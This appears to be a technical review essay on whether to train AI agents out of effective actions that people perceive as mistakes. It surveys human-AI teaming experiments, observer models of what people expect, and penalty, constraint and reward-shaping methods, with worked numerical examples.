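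Their results are mixed. They simulated the users and gave the team 1 point for a correct decision, took away 1 for a wrong one, and took away half a point whenever the user did the work. For a simple classifier predicting deaths in hospital, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%, while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the expected score depends partly on the confidence the classifier assigns to the right answer. When they counted only the final decisions, the score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The same thing happened on all four of their real datasets. A less accurate model can improve a team's results in theory, but a developer who trains one should check the decisions people actually make.

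### Training partners who don't react like people

An action that people react badly to will survive training if the agent's training partners react well to it. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) show how much partners can differ in *Who is Helping Whom?*. They tested four agents designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soups. In one kitchen, where neither player could make a soup alone, the average scores were as follows:

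| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a learned model of human play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 200 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 140 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 100 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 80 | 120 | 35 |

Even with models built to imitate people, the agents scored about three to four times as high as they did with real people. Some of the difference may be due to skill, since 23 of the 36 people recruited had no experience of the game. But the agents also failed to respond to their partners. In a second kitchen, where cooperation was optional, people often put ingredients on the counter for the agents to pick up, and the agents left 70% to 98% of these ingredients unused.

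A developer who sees a conflict between performance and what people accept should therefore check who the agent played with when its performance was measured. If it played with copies of itself, the conflict may disappear when it plays with people.

### An experiment on preference and performance

Sometimes the conflict is real. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of it with a simple video game. Targets worth up to 15 points drift across a circular arena, and a person and an agent each choose which to intercept, aiming for the highest team score. A target disappears once either player catches it. The arena held at most 5 targets at a time in one condition and at most 15 in the other.

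The researchers wrote five agents, all based on the same planning program:

- Ignorant plans the most valuable sequence of up to three targets and takes no account of what the person is chasing.
- Omit does the same, but leaves the person's chosen target alone, along with any others in the person's path.
- Divide is a version of Omit that also keeps to the half of the arena where the person isn't.
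- Delay is a version of Omit that pauses before choosing a new target, for about as long as the person has recently been taking.
- Bottom-Feeder is a version of Omit that goes for the least valuable targets.

The analysis covered 287 participants. Each partnered with two of the five agents and played a three-minute round with each agent in both conditions. The agents changed names and colours between conditions, so participants had reason to think the second pair was new. After each pair of rounds, participants rated both agents and chose the one they preferred. The table shows how often participants chose each agent, as a percentage of the pairings that included it.

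| Agent | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20 | 23 |
| Omit | 65 | 62 |
| Divide | 49 | 68 |
| Delay | 50 | 54 |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67 | 44 |

The Ignorant agent scored more points than any other agent, but with few targets its human partners scored clearly less than other people did. With up to 5 targets, its teams still had the highest total, closely followed by Omit's. With up to 15, Omit's teams scored slightly more than Ignorant's, but the difference was not significant.

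So the number of points a team lost by using a popular agent depended on which one the developer picked. When targets were scarce, the most popular agent, Bottom-Feeder, lowered the team's score. Omit was almost as popular and lowered it very little. When targets were plentiful, Omit didn't lower the score by any amount that the researchers could detect. Divide was more popular than Omit, but Mayer and colleagues name Omit and Ignorant as the reasonable choices for a team that cares only about its score.

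Neither the person's own score nor the agent's predicted people's choices. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that "stole" from them by catching a target the person had marked first. Evidence for an effect of steals was weak when there were plenty of other targets. These and the other measurements from the game predicted 62% of choices correctly. Questionnaire answers predicted more than 80%, but people gave those answers immediately before choosing, so the two were bound to agree.

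The experiment is good evidence that people will reject a high-scoring partner, but it doesn't show that they do so because the partner seems to make mistakes. When there were few targets, participants rated Ignorant as just as competent as Divide and Delay. They objected to Ignorant taking their targets, which an agent can avoid with little loss of performance because there is usually another target to go for. A surprising move that wins a game may have no such alternative.

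The planning program behind all five agents switched plans only if the new one was at least 20% better. Mayer and colleagues chose this threshold after pilot participants found that agents seemed erratic when they switched more readily. So all five agents, even Ignorant, already skipped some good actions that looked bad, and Mayer and colleagues did not report how many points the agents lost as a result.

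Participants also had to finish each round. If they could have stopped playing with Ignorant, its advantage when there were few targets might not have lasted, because it would score nothing for the team if nobody played with it. Dislike can take longer to change people's behaviour than an experiment lasts.

### Objections to working with an AI at all

People may also change their behaviour because of what they believe the agent is. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, asked teams of three to steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. Ten teams had three participants. Twelve others had two participants and "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI agent. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and always controlled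 the speed.

The teams with Alice got through significantly fewer rings. The difference was significant for the medium and small rings but not for the largest ones. Participants pressed their controls more often when they worked with Alice, although she acted about as often as the participants who had her job in other teams. They also talked less. Over three sessions they came to trust Alice more, and by the end they rated her about as helpful as a human in the same role, but their teams still did worse.

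The belief that Alice was an AI may not be the only reason for the gap. The researchers ran the two kinds of team in separate phases with different participants. They also altered Alice's voice, and she used a monitor and keyboard while the others wore headsets and held controllers. The voice can't explain the whole gap, because it remained in trials where nobody was allowed to talk, but the equipment might explain some of it. Qin and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the AI's limited ability to adapt to people, but this explanation is odd because a person was playing the AI.

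Changing the agent's actions cannot remove any part of the loss that the label causes. A developer can check when people start to compensate. Particular actions are a reasonable target for training if people compensate mainly after those actions, but training them out is unlikely to help if people compensate from the first minute, before the agent has done anything strange.

### The case for a penalty

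In principle, an agent trained with real people would need no penalty for actions that spoil coordination, but people can't play enough games. Biswas and colleagues trained agents for 5 million time steps in one experiment, while their final user study had 31 participants. A penalty on actions that people tend to misread is an easy way to correct for training partners that never misread them. The strongest objection is that the penalty is the same whether the partner is a novice who will be confused or an expert who will understand. A developer with enough data should instead model how different partners respond, and use a penalty only where the model is poor.

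Another argument for training the action out is that people may stop using an agent that takes it, and the agent can't help them once they do. Participants turned down Mayer and colleagues' highest-scoring agent in about four pairings out of five. As with advice, the overall benefit is the agent's value multiplied by the share of people who keep using it, plus what the others achieve without it. A forced choice between two agents may be weak evidence that people would stop using one, since they put up with plenty of software they dislike. A longer trial could measure how many people stop using the agent. If hardly anyone does, adoption is not a reason to train the action out.

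Trust is harder to count as a benefit in itself. People will trust an agent more if it looks sensible, and early trust may help later if they then accept advice they would otherwise have refused. But trust in Alice rose across three sessions, and the gap in performance did not close. People also need to distrust an agent when it is wrong, and an agent trained to avoid suspicious-looking actions gives them fewer signs that it is wrong. A fair argument for penalizing such actions is that false alarms also do harm, because people who see many harmless oddities stop paying attention to the serious ones.

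Finally, some people may have a right to an AI partner whose actions they can understand, even if it performs worse. A worker standing next to a robot arm needs to know where it will move. It seems unfair to hold a doctor responsible for a prescription she signed if she had no way to assess the advice behind it. But other people have claims too. The patient wants the treatment that works, and may not care whether the doctor would have thought of it. If an explanation would let the doctor assess the advice, providing one respects both claims better than training the agent not to give the advice.

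### The case against a penalty

The obvious objection to training an action out is that it can lower performance. If the action really is task-optimal with the people who will use the agent, removing it can't raise the expected return. But the loss is sometimes tiny. Omit lost very little performance by leaving people's targets alone. Biswas and colleagues added a reward for useful handovers between partners to the training of three agents, and the agents made more of them while their task scores stayed about the same. Those results were preliminary and came from training, not from games with people. In both cases the agents also had other good actions available. A developer can't assume the loss will be as small for an action that is much better than every alternative.

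Observers may also be wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car parts retailer, in which merchants overrode a program's recommendations 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.77%. A program trained to avoid being overridden would have learned to repeat the merchants' errors. But overrides often contain useful information. The same merchants increased profits when they overrode forecasts for products with growing sales, for which the program had little history. Some of Alibaba's workers used smaller boxes than the program recommended because they could see that an item would fold. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes a system for clinics based on this idea. Earlier programs treated a clinician's departure from the recommended treatment as evidence of the clinician's error, but this one treats it as evidence about how to improve the recommendation.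 Neither assumption always holds. The developer needs an independent estimate of each action's value to know which objections were right.

A penalty could also prevent discoveries. AlphaGo might never have played move 37 if DeepMind had trained it to avoid moves that professionals would call mistakes, and people do learn from unfamiliar moves. Training two versions is a fairly good answer to this objection. Researchers can study the unrestricted agent for new ideas while other people work with the restricted one. Training both costs more, and it helps only if someone studies the unrestricted version.

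I find no equally good answer to the last objection, bias towards the familiar.

A penalty based on people's objections preserves the habits of the people who objected. In the treatment example, a doctor who follows 80% of the advice does best if the program recommends what the doctor already does. The program then never suggests the better treatment, so the doctor never gets the practice that would make it worth suggesting. The penalty need not be permanent, though. A developer can collect objections again every few months, from people with different levels of experience, and lower the penalty for actions that people have come to accept. But people can only get used to actions they sometimes see, so the agent would have to keep taking a few of the penalized actions where the stakes are low.

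### A decision test

A developer who is considering whether to train out a particular action can work through these questions in order.

1. Does the action still give a better result than the alternative when the partners are real people, or a model that predicts their responses well? If it doesn't, train it out, preferably by improving the training partners.
2. Are people objecting to something that the reward leaves out, such as a customer's waiting time? If so, correct the reward.
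3. Do people react to this action in particular? If they behave the same way before it happens, or whenever they believe that their partner is an AI, removing it will probably achieve nothing.
4. Does the result stay better over a trial long enough for people to give up on the agent? If too many of them leave, count that loss and return to the first question.
5. If only dislike remains, is there a similar action that people accept and that costs little, as Omit's choices did? If there is, use it. Otherwise try an explanation, and remove the action only if the loss is smaller than a limit set before the trial. When the loss would fall on someone else, such as a patient, that limit should be close to zero.

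## Modelling what the observer expects

Training an agent to avoid perceived mistakes requires a judgement, at every step, about which actions people would object to. People can't supply all those judgements. At five seconds a step, one person would need about 7,000 hours, more than three working years, to judge the 5 million steps of Biswas and colleagues' training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, or make assumptions about them, and build an *observer model* that predicts the rest.

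### Two models of one task

As the first section explained, a good action can look like a mistake when the agent's own model of the task differs from the model that the observer attributes to it. Researchers in automated planning use the observer's model to work out which plans the observer expects. Sreedharan and colleagues define the *inexplicability* of a plan π as its distance D from the nearest expected plan π′:

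inexplicability(π) = min D(π, π′), over all plans π′ that the observer expects

The minimum is there because people usually accept more than one way of doing something. In the park example, both of the equally short paths around the pond have an inexplicability of zero.

The agent then looks for a plan with a low total of cost and inexplicability. It can't simply follow the observer's model, because the expected plan may be too expensive or even impossible. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot waiter whose customers expect it to pass between two tables, where it cannot go. (They suggest that the restaurant could put up barriers, so that customers expect the route the robot has to take.)

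To use this definition, a developer must obtain the observer's model and choose a distance measure. There are four main ways to do this.

### A hand-written rule

The easiest observer model to build is a rule that a programmer writes by hand. The counts of one-turn errors in Hanabi use such a rule. In effect, the observer knows the game's rules and the literal content of every hint, considers only the current turn, and objects to any dominated move. For robots that move through space, Sreedharan and colleagues say that developers can reasonably assume people expect the robot to move in a straight line, so they don't need to learn a model.

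A rule needs no data, and anyone can read it and see what it will penalise. But it covers only the objections the programmer thought of, which were a minority of the objections in the 2025 Hanabi experiment. A rule is therefore a good choice only when the team already knows which few errors it wants to remove.

### Predicting labels from distances between plans

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, wrote out the observer's model by hand but learned from people how much each kind of departure from it matters. They compared each of the agent's plans with the nearest expected plan in three ways, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

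- *Action distance* is the share of the actions appearing in either plan that do not appear in both. It ignores their order.
- *Causal-link distance* is the same calculation for causal links, which are cases where one action brings about a condition that the next action needs.
- *State-sequence distance* compares the situation after each step of one plan with the situation after the same step of the other, and averages the differences.

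Suppose a car has to make three sideways moves to change lanes. People expect it to switch on its indicator before making them, but it switches the indicator on afterwards. The action distance is 0, because both plans contain the same actions. If the state consists only of the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the two plans' states have nothing in common after each of the first three steps and are identical after the fourth, so the state-sequence distance is 0.75.

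People then label each action in a set of plans as explicable or not, and a plan's score is the fraction of its actions labelled explicable. A regression learns to predict this score from the three distances, and the planner uses the prediction to search for explicable plans. The planner keeps searching after it finds a first solution, because a plan's score can rise or fall as actions are added. For example, if a car parks neatly and then switches on its indicator, the last action lowers the plan's score.

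In the first of two studies, 20 licensed drivers watched simulations of a self-driving car. Each driver scored about eight of 40 plans, giving 159 scores in total. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers used the majority answers to write the observer's model. The best regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), had an R² of 0.90, meaning it accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores. In the second study, a robot delivered drinks and electronic devices around an office. Two people labelled each of 20 plans, and the R² was 0.75.

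These figures measure how closely the regression fitted the scores. With so few plans, a flexible method like a random forest can fit well and still predict badly, so new problems are a better test. On 13 new driving problems, ten people scored the planner's explicable plans higher than the most efficient plans every time. In six of the 13, the explicable plan was just as efficient. On eight new delivery problems, nine people also scored the explicable plans higher, but these plans were less efficient because the robot made separate trips for drinks and devices.

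The plan that observers expected from the delivery robot also had a practical benefit, because a robot that carries a cup and a laptop on the same tray might spill the drink on the laptop. Using one tray was optimal in the robot's model only because that model left out this risk, so the observer's model was arguably the better of the two.

A developer who cannot write out the observer's model can train a program to predict how people would label an agent's actions. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a method in which people label each action in a plan with the sub-task it serves. The program learns to predict these labels for new plans, and an action counts as inexplicable if the program predicts no sub-task for it.

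### A noisily rational observer

Distances between whole plans are awkward in reinforcement learning, where the agent chooses one action at a time and chance affects what happens next. A common alternative is to assume that the observer expects the agent to aim for the best action and sometimes miss. The observer expects action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(β Q_H(s,a))

Q_H is the observer's estimate of the action's value. The number β sets how strongly the observer expects good actions over bad ones. At β = 0 they expect every action equally, and as β grows they come to expect only the action they think is best.

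Actions A and B from the first section bring immediate rewards of 2 and 0. A third action, C, brings 1 now and 1 on the next step. The discount is still 0.9, and the observer counts only the immediate reward. With β = 1, the exponentials are e² = 7.39 for A, e⁰ = 1 for B and e¹ = 2.72 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities.

| Action | True value Q | Observer's estimate Q_H | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 3 |
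|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 2 | 66.5% | 95.0% |
| B | 4.5 | 0 | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| C | 1.9 | 1 | 24.5% | 4.7% |

Of the three actions, B is the best for the task, but the observer expects it least. C would surprise them less, even though it is the worst.

To judge whether an action will look like a mistake, it is better to compare its probability with that of the most expected action than to use its probability alone. If ten actions look equally good, the observer expects each of them only 10% of the time but objects to none. The logarithm of the ratio between the most expected action's probability and the chosen action's is β times the difference in Q_H, which is how much worse the chosen action looks to the observer than the best option. With β = 1, the logarithm is 0 for A, 1 for C and 2 for B.

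The formula covers only random error. If people systematically believe something false, the developer has to identify that belief by other means and build it into Q_H. The developer can compute Q_H by running a planner that looks only two or three steps ahead, or one that works from the facts people can see. The developer can then choose the β that best predicts a sample of real judgements.

### Learning from which behaviour people expected more

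In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang (2022) learn the observer model from comparisons, without specifying what the observer believes. Their example is a drone that normally flies straight to its destination but can't in a strong wind. A wide curve would be the most efficient route, but an observer who doesn't know about the wind would find a zigzag closer to the straight line they expected.

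The agent's objective has two parts:

expected return − λ × KL(p_A ‖ p_H)

Here p_A(τ) is the probability that the agent produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, in the real environment, and p_H(τ) is the probability the observer assigns to the same trajectory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log p_A(τ) − log p_H(τ) over the trajectories the agent produces. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The developer chooses the weight λ.

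The difficulty is that nobody knows p_H. Its logarithm, though, is a sum over the steps of the trajectory, apart from a constant for the starting state:

log p_H(τ) = Σ [log π_H(a|s) + log T_H(s′|s,a)]

T_H is what the observer believes about how actions change the world, so T_H(s′|s,a) is the probability they give to ending up in state s′. π_H is the policy they expect, which depends on those beliefs and also on what they want the agent to do. A developer could try to learn beliefs and wishes separately, but that takes a great deal of data. Gong and Zhang point out that the objective uses only the sum of the two logarithms. They replace this sum with a single learned function, u_H(s,a), which they call a *surrogate reward*. (Strictly, the sum also depends on the next state, s′, which u_H does not take as an input. But the objective needs only the average over next states.)

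One passenger might expect a car to brake because she thinks brakes work well on ice, and another because he dislikes sudden lane changes. Both can have the same surrogate reward, and the agent can accommodate both without distinguishing their reasons. But the developer can't tell from the surrogate reward whether an objection comes from a false belief or from a preference that the task reward leaves out.

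Substituting u_H into the objective gives the agent a new reward at each step: the task reward plus λ times the sum of three terms. These are u_H, the randomness of the agent's policy (which many reinforcement learning methods already reward), and the randomness of the environment. Where outcomes depend mostly on chance, the agent's choices matter less and its trajectories are more likely to match what the observer expects. As a side effect, the third term gives a robot a reason to prefer slippery ground, so developers who use the method should check for this.

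The training procedure repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts according to its current policy, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program uses the stored data to estimate how the environment responds to each action.
3. It picks pairs of short segments from the agent's behaviour, favouring those it is least sure about, and asks a person which of the two they expected more.
4. It fits u_H to the answers. It assumes that the person chooses segment 1 with probability exp(U₁) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)), where U₁ and U₂ are the sums of u_H over the two segments.
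5. It updates the policy using the new reward.

The segments come from the agent's own recent behaviour, so people get to judge new habits as the agent acquires them.

### How well the method worked

Gong and Zhang first tested the method on four simulated navigation tasks, with simulated observers who held false beliefs. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a pit. In two of the tasks, the observer overestimated the robot's risk of falling in when it passed near the pit. The explicable agent took a detour around the pit, and its average returns were 95.5 and 94.1, compared with 97.5 and 95.7 for an agent trained on the task alone.

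In the other two tasks, the observer expected the robot to slip on ice and manage well on sand. When the robot could cross the sand slowly, the explicable agent took the sandy route and gave up about one point. When the robot would have got stuck in the sand, the agent ignored the observer's expectation and took the icy route. An agent trained only to do what the observer expected had an average return of −50.8 in that task.

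The routes are better evidence than the paper's explicability scores. Those scores are supposed to measure closeness to the observer's expectations, but they are almost identical to the returns. In one case, the score is −50.79 and the return is −50.76. Most of the scores are also far above zero, although a negative KL divergence cannot be positive.

Gong and Zhang also checked that the explicable agent behaved like an ordinary one when the observer had no false beliefs. Raising λ from 0 to 3 moved the agent's routes from the most efficient towards those the observer most expected. They tuned λ by hand for each task and found no general rule for setting it.

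They then tried the method with real people and a simulated car. The car in front slows suddenly on a sleety day, when brakes don't work well. Of the 14 people who gave valid answers in the training phase, 12 still expected the brakes to work well. Another 11 people rated the resulting agents from 1 to 10.

| Agent | What it did | Average rating | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task alone | Steered into the other lane at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |
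| Trained on expectations alone | Braked and stayed in its lane | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Explicable Policy Search | Braked, then changed lanes | 7.6 | 11.0 |

The explicable agent got the highest rating, and its return was about 8% lower than that of the agent trained on the task alone. The result is promising, but the evidence is weak. The statistical test (p = 0.037) shows only that the three agents' ratings were not all the same, which doesn't establish that the explicable agent beat each of the others. The test also treated the 33 ratings as independent, although 11 people each rated all three agents.

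### What a "mistake" label measures

Gong and Zhang asked people which behaviour they expected more. Developers who train agents on human comparisons more often ask which behaviour people prefer, and they usually assume that people add up the reward in each segment and tend to choose the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond instead to *regret*, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available:

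regret of a segment = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and Q*(s,a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. A task-optimal action therefore has zero regret.

One example compares two driving segments. In the first, a car drives fast towards a brick wall, and the segment ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes an imminent crash and only scrapes the wall. The first car has collected more reward because it hasn't hit anything yet. Most people would still prefer the second segment, as the regret model predicts.

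Knox and colleagues tested the idea with 50 people recruited online, who learned to steer a delivery van around a grid and then gave 1,812 preferences between pairs of short segments. The regret model's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the reward-sum model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that people's actual answers were typically given probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% respectively. The regret model described people's preferences better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few preferences to learn from, though both models did well with many.

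If people judge by regret, a developer should take "mistake" to mean that the observer thought a better action was available, not that the action earned a low reward. An agent that gains one point when it could have gained three has made a mistake, but losing one point is not a mistake if every alternative loses two. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when developers miss this distinction.

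A 2023 paper notes that many methods for learning a reward from human preferences assume people choose by adding up rewards, although regret describes real preferences better. These methods may therefore learn something closer to a measure of how good each decision was than to a reward.

Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the true values of actions, whereas a perceived mistake depends on the observer's estimates of those values, Q_H. If the observer wants what the task rewards but still calls a task-optimal action a mistake, their Q_H must be wrong. For a noisily rational observer, the log probability they assign to an action is −β times its regret under Q_H, plus a term that is the same for every action in that state. Such an observer, comparing two actions in the same state, should therefore give the same answer to "which did you expect more?" and "which was the smaller mistake?"

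Comparisons are harder to interpret when the two segments start in different states. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that when both segments start in the same state, the value of that state cancels out of the difference in regret. A team that wants to know whether an action looks like a mistake should therefore show people two continuations from the same state.

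### Novices and experts

The regret model assumes that people can tell good play from bad, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of people with less expertise. *SP3O* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that the person understands what tends to happen under the policy they are watching. This seems more realistic for a novice, who may be able to guess what an agent will do next without knowing what it ought to do.

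A single observer model also leaves out disagreement among observers. The 20 drivers in Kulkarni and colleagues' study were almost evenly divided on two of the eight questions: whether a car should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the centre of its lane, and how it should pass a parked emergency vehicle. The researchers left both questions out of the observer's model, so it could not predict objections on either point.

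Averaging observers' expectations can hide disagreement between groups. If half the observers expect an action 95% of the time and the other half expect it 5% of the time, the average is 50%, and the model treats the action as unremarkable even though half the people watching will object to it. If people's answers fall into groups like this, the developer should fit a separate model to each group and use the one that matches the people who will work with the agent.

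### Expectations that change

Observers also learn from what they see. Gong and Zhang assume that an observer's false beliefs do not easily change while the observer watches the agent. They consider this reasonable for deep-seated biases, but not when the observer lacks information that the agent has.

*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes an observer who holds several possible models of the robot, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after every action. The paper's planning program scores each action by how much the observer expects it at that moment, then averages these scores to rate the whole plan.

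Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that traffic is heavy. They expect a taxi to pick up a nearby passenger 70% of the time in heavy traffic and 20% of the time in light traffic, so they initially expect a nearby pickup with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30%. After they see one, their estimate of the chance of heavy traffic rises to 0.14 / 0.30, or about 47%. A second nearby pickup would surprise them less than the first, because they now expect one with a probability of about 43%.

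Hanni and Zhang tested a similar case with 60 people, 20 for each of three plans. A taxi had to collect four of eight guests, and distant guests paid double. They told participants it was early morning, to suggest light traffic, but traffic was in fact heavy. The most profitable plan alternated between distant and nearby guests and earned 5.2. The plan that fitted the initial belief in light traffic collected only distant guests and lost 2.4. The "active" plan, which allowed for changing beliefs, collected one distant guest and then three nearby ones, and earned 4.2.

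People who watched the active plan came to believe that traffic was heavy. Those who watched the most profitable plan gave mixed answers, and those who watched the plan with only distant guests thought traffic was light. So beliefs changed, and a fixed model of what people expected at the start would have cost the taxi a lot of money. The evidence that people found the active plan easier to follow is weaker. They reported less mental workload with it than with the most profitable plan (p = 0.016), but the difference from the plan with only distant guests was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.064).

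If developers record how many games each person had played with the agent before giving each label, the observer model can learn how objections fade as people play more games with it.

### Hindsight

People may also judge an action by how it turned out. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and has a 1 in 200 chance of paying $100. On average the buyer loses 50 cents, so buying it has a regret of 0.5 whether or not the ticket wins. Someone who judges by results would call the purchase a small mistake if the ticket loses and a brilliant decision if it wins.

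Knox and colleagues give a formula for each kind of judge. For someone who judges decisions, the regret of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), as before. For someone who judges results, r + V*(s′) replaces Q*(s,a), where r is the reward the action actually brought and V*(s′) is the value of the state it led to. They suspect that people can judge either way, and that instructions or the design of the questionnaire can influence which they choose. Their experiment couldn't show which is more common, because the van's movements were deterministic.

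The developer therefore has to match the formula to when people gave their labels. The first formula suits labels given before people see the result, and the second may suit labels given afterwards. Mixing the two kinds of label would train the observer model to classify the same action in the same state as a mistake in some cases but not in others, depending on luck that the agent could not have foreseen.

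## Penalties, constraints and trust in the training objective

Developers can use an observer model during training in several ways. They can reduce the agent's reward for each action the model marks as a mistake. They can set a minimum return, so that the agent avoids such actions only as far as it can while still meeting that minimum. Or they can include the person's trust in the agent's model of the world, as a variable that rises and falls with the agent's behaviour and affects its later results.

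An invented example shows how these differ. A delivery robot can choose between two routes. The odd route earns 10 points but includes one action that looks like a mistake to the people watching. The ordinary route earns 8 points and includes no such action. Later rewards count in full (γ = 1).

### A penalty for each perceived mistake

With a penalty, the agent's reward at each step becomes

r(s,a) − λc(s,a)

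where c(s,a) is 1 if the observer model marks the action as a perceived mistake and 0 if it doesn't. It can also be a number in between, such as the probability that a person would object. The developer chooses the weight λ.

The odd route is now worth 10 − λ and the ordinary route is still worth 8, so the robot switches to the ordinary route when λ exceeds 2. The change is sudden, so a developer will see no difference in behaviour between weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, or between weights of 3 and 30.

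The weight is the most return that the agent will give up to avoid one flagged action. To see why, write J for a policy's expected return and C for its expected number of flagged actions. Let π* be the best policy for the task and π′ the best policy once the penalty applies. Then π′ must score at least as well as π* with the penalty included:

J(π′) − λC(π′) ≥ J(π*) − λC(π*)

Rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ λ[C(π*) − C(π′)]

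This helps a developer choose λ when the reward has a clear unit. If each point is worth a euro, λ is the amount the developer would pay to prevent one objection. But λ alone doesn't limit the total reward the agent gives up. If the best policy for the task contains 50 flagged actions, the agent could give up as much as 50λ to avoid them.

If the observer model is wrong and people wouldn't object to the flagged action, any weight above 2 makes the robot lose 2 points for no benefit. If the model also wrongly flags one action on the ordinary route, both routes lose λ, and no weight will make the robot switch.

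Occasional errors add up over a long route. Suppose the odd route takes 11 steps and the ordinary one takes 20, and the model wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. On average the odd route collects 1.5 flags, one real and half a false one, and the ordinary route collects 1. They now differ by only half a flag, so λ has to exceed 4 before the robot switches. If the ordinary route took 40 steps, it would collect two false flags, and the penalty would push the robot towards the odd route. A developer should therefore measure how often the model flags ordinary behaviour before choosing a weight. (An agent may also learn to exploit the model's errors, a problem for later checks.)

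### Why potential-based shaping doesn't help

Developers often add terms to a reward to speed up learning. A popular form, *potential-based shaping*, has the advantage of not changing which policy is best, but this also means it cannot make the best policy avoid an action that is optimal for the task but looks wrong.

The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

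F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that starts in s₀, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect. The same is true from any later state, so shaping changes the value of every action in state s by the same amount:

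Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The action with the highest value therefore stays the same. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). It holds for tasks that go on indefinitely if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, and for tasks that end if the final state has a potential of zero.

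Suppose the developer gives a potential of −5 to the place on the odd route where the robot seems to go wrong, and 0 to everywhere else. The robot loses 5 points when it arrives there and gets them back when it leaves, so the odd route still returns 10 points and the ordinary route 8. The robot may try the ordinary route first while it is learning, but with enough training it will settle on the odd one.

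The guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of rewards that change during training. It may not hold if a developer derives the potentials from an observer model and keeps retraining that model as the agent learns.

### A floor under the return

A constraint replaces the price λ with a limit. The agent minimises perceived mistakes as long as it keeps a certain fraction δ of the best possible return:

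minimise C(π), subject to J(π) ≥ δJ(π*)

The best return in the example is 10. With δ = 0.9 the floor is 9, which rules out the ordinary route, so the robot keeps taking the odd one. With δ = 0.75 the floor is 7.5, so both routes are acceptable, and the robot takes the ordinary one because it has no flagged actions. At this setting the robot can't lose more than a quarter of the best return, however bad the observer model is.

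The developer can also reverse the constraint and maximise return subject to a limit on perceived mistakes. With a limit of zero, the robot takes the ordinary route even if that route's return is only 1 point. This version makes sense when avoiding an objection matters more than increasing the return, as it might for a robot arm next to a worker, and when the developer has good reason to trust the flags.

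A floor on average return can make an agent behave inconsistently if it may choose at random. With a floor of 9, the robot could take each route half the time. Its average return would be exactly 9, and it would take half a flagged action per trip on average, fewer than if it always took the odd route. But people would see a robot that keeps changing its route for no apparent reason. A developer who wants consistent behaviour should allow only policies that always choose the same action in the same state.

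### Safe Explicable Planning

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) restricts the agent to such policies. The method uses the agent's model of the task and the observer's model, which share states and actions but can differ in the rewards, the discount and the effects of actions. It maximises the return that the policy would earn if the observer's model were true, rather than counting flagged actions. This assumes that a rational observer expects policies that score well in their own model.

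The floor applies to the return in the agent's model, and it has to hold in every state:

V^π(s) ≥ δV*(s)

V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, and V*(s) is the best achievable. The agent therefore stays above the floor even if something puts it in a state it doesn't usually reach.

One acceptable policy may look better to the observer from some states and worse from others, so there can be several solutions. The method looks for the *Pareto set*, which contains every acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy beats. One policy beats another if it does at least as well in the observer's model from every state and better from at least one. The search has four steps:

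1. Solve the task without considering the observer.
2. In each state, remove every action whose value is less than δ times the value of the best action. Even perfect play afterwards could not bring the return back above the floor. With δ = 0.9, this step removes the turn onto the ordinary route, because 8 is less than 9.
3. Start from the best policy for the task and change one action at a time, always to one that is no better for the task. Stop following a line of changes once the return falls below the floor in any state, since further changes of this kind can't raise it.
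4. Of the policies found, keep those that no other beats in the observer's model.

The third step has to check the floor again because several losses can together break the floor even when each is small enough to pass the second step. Hanni and colleagues prove that this search finds the whole Pareto set.

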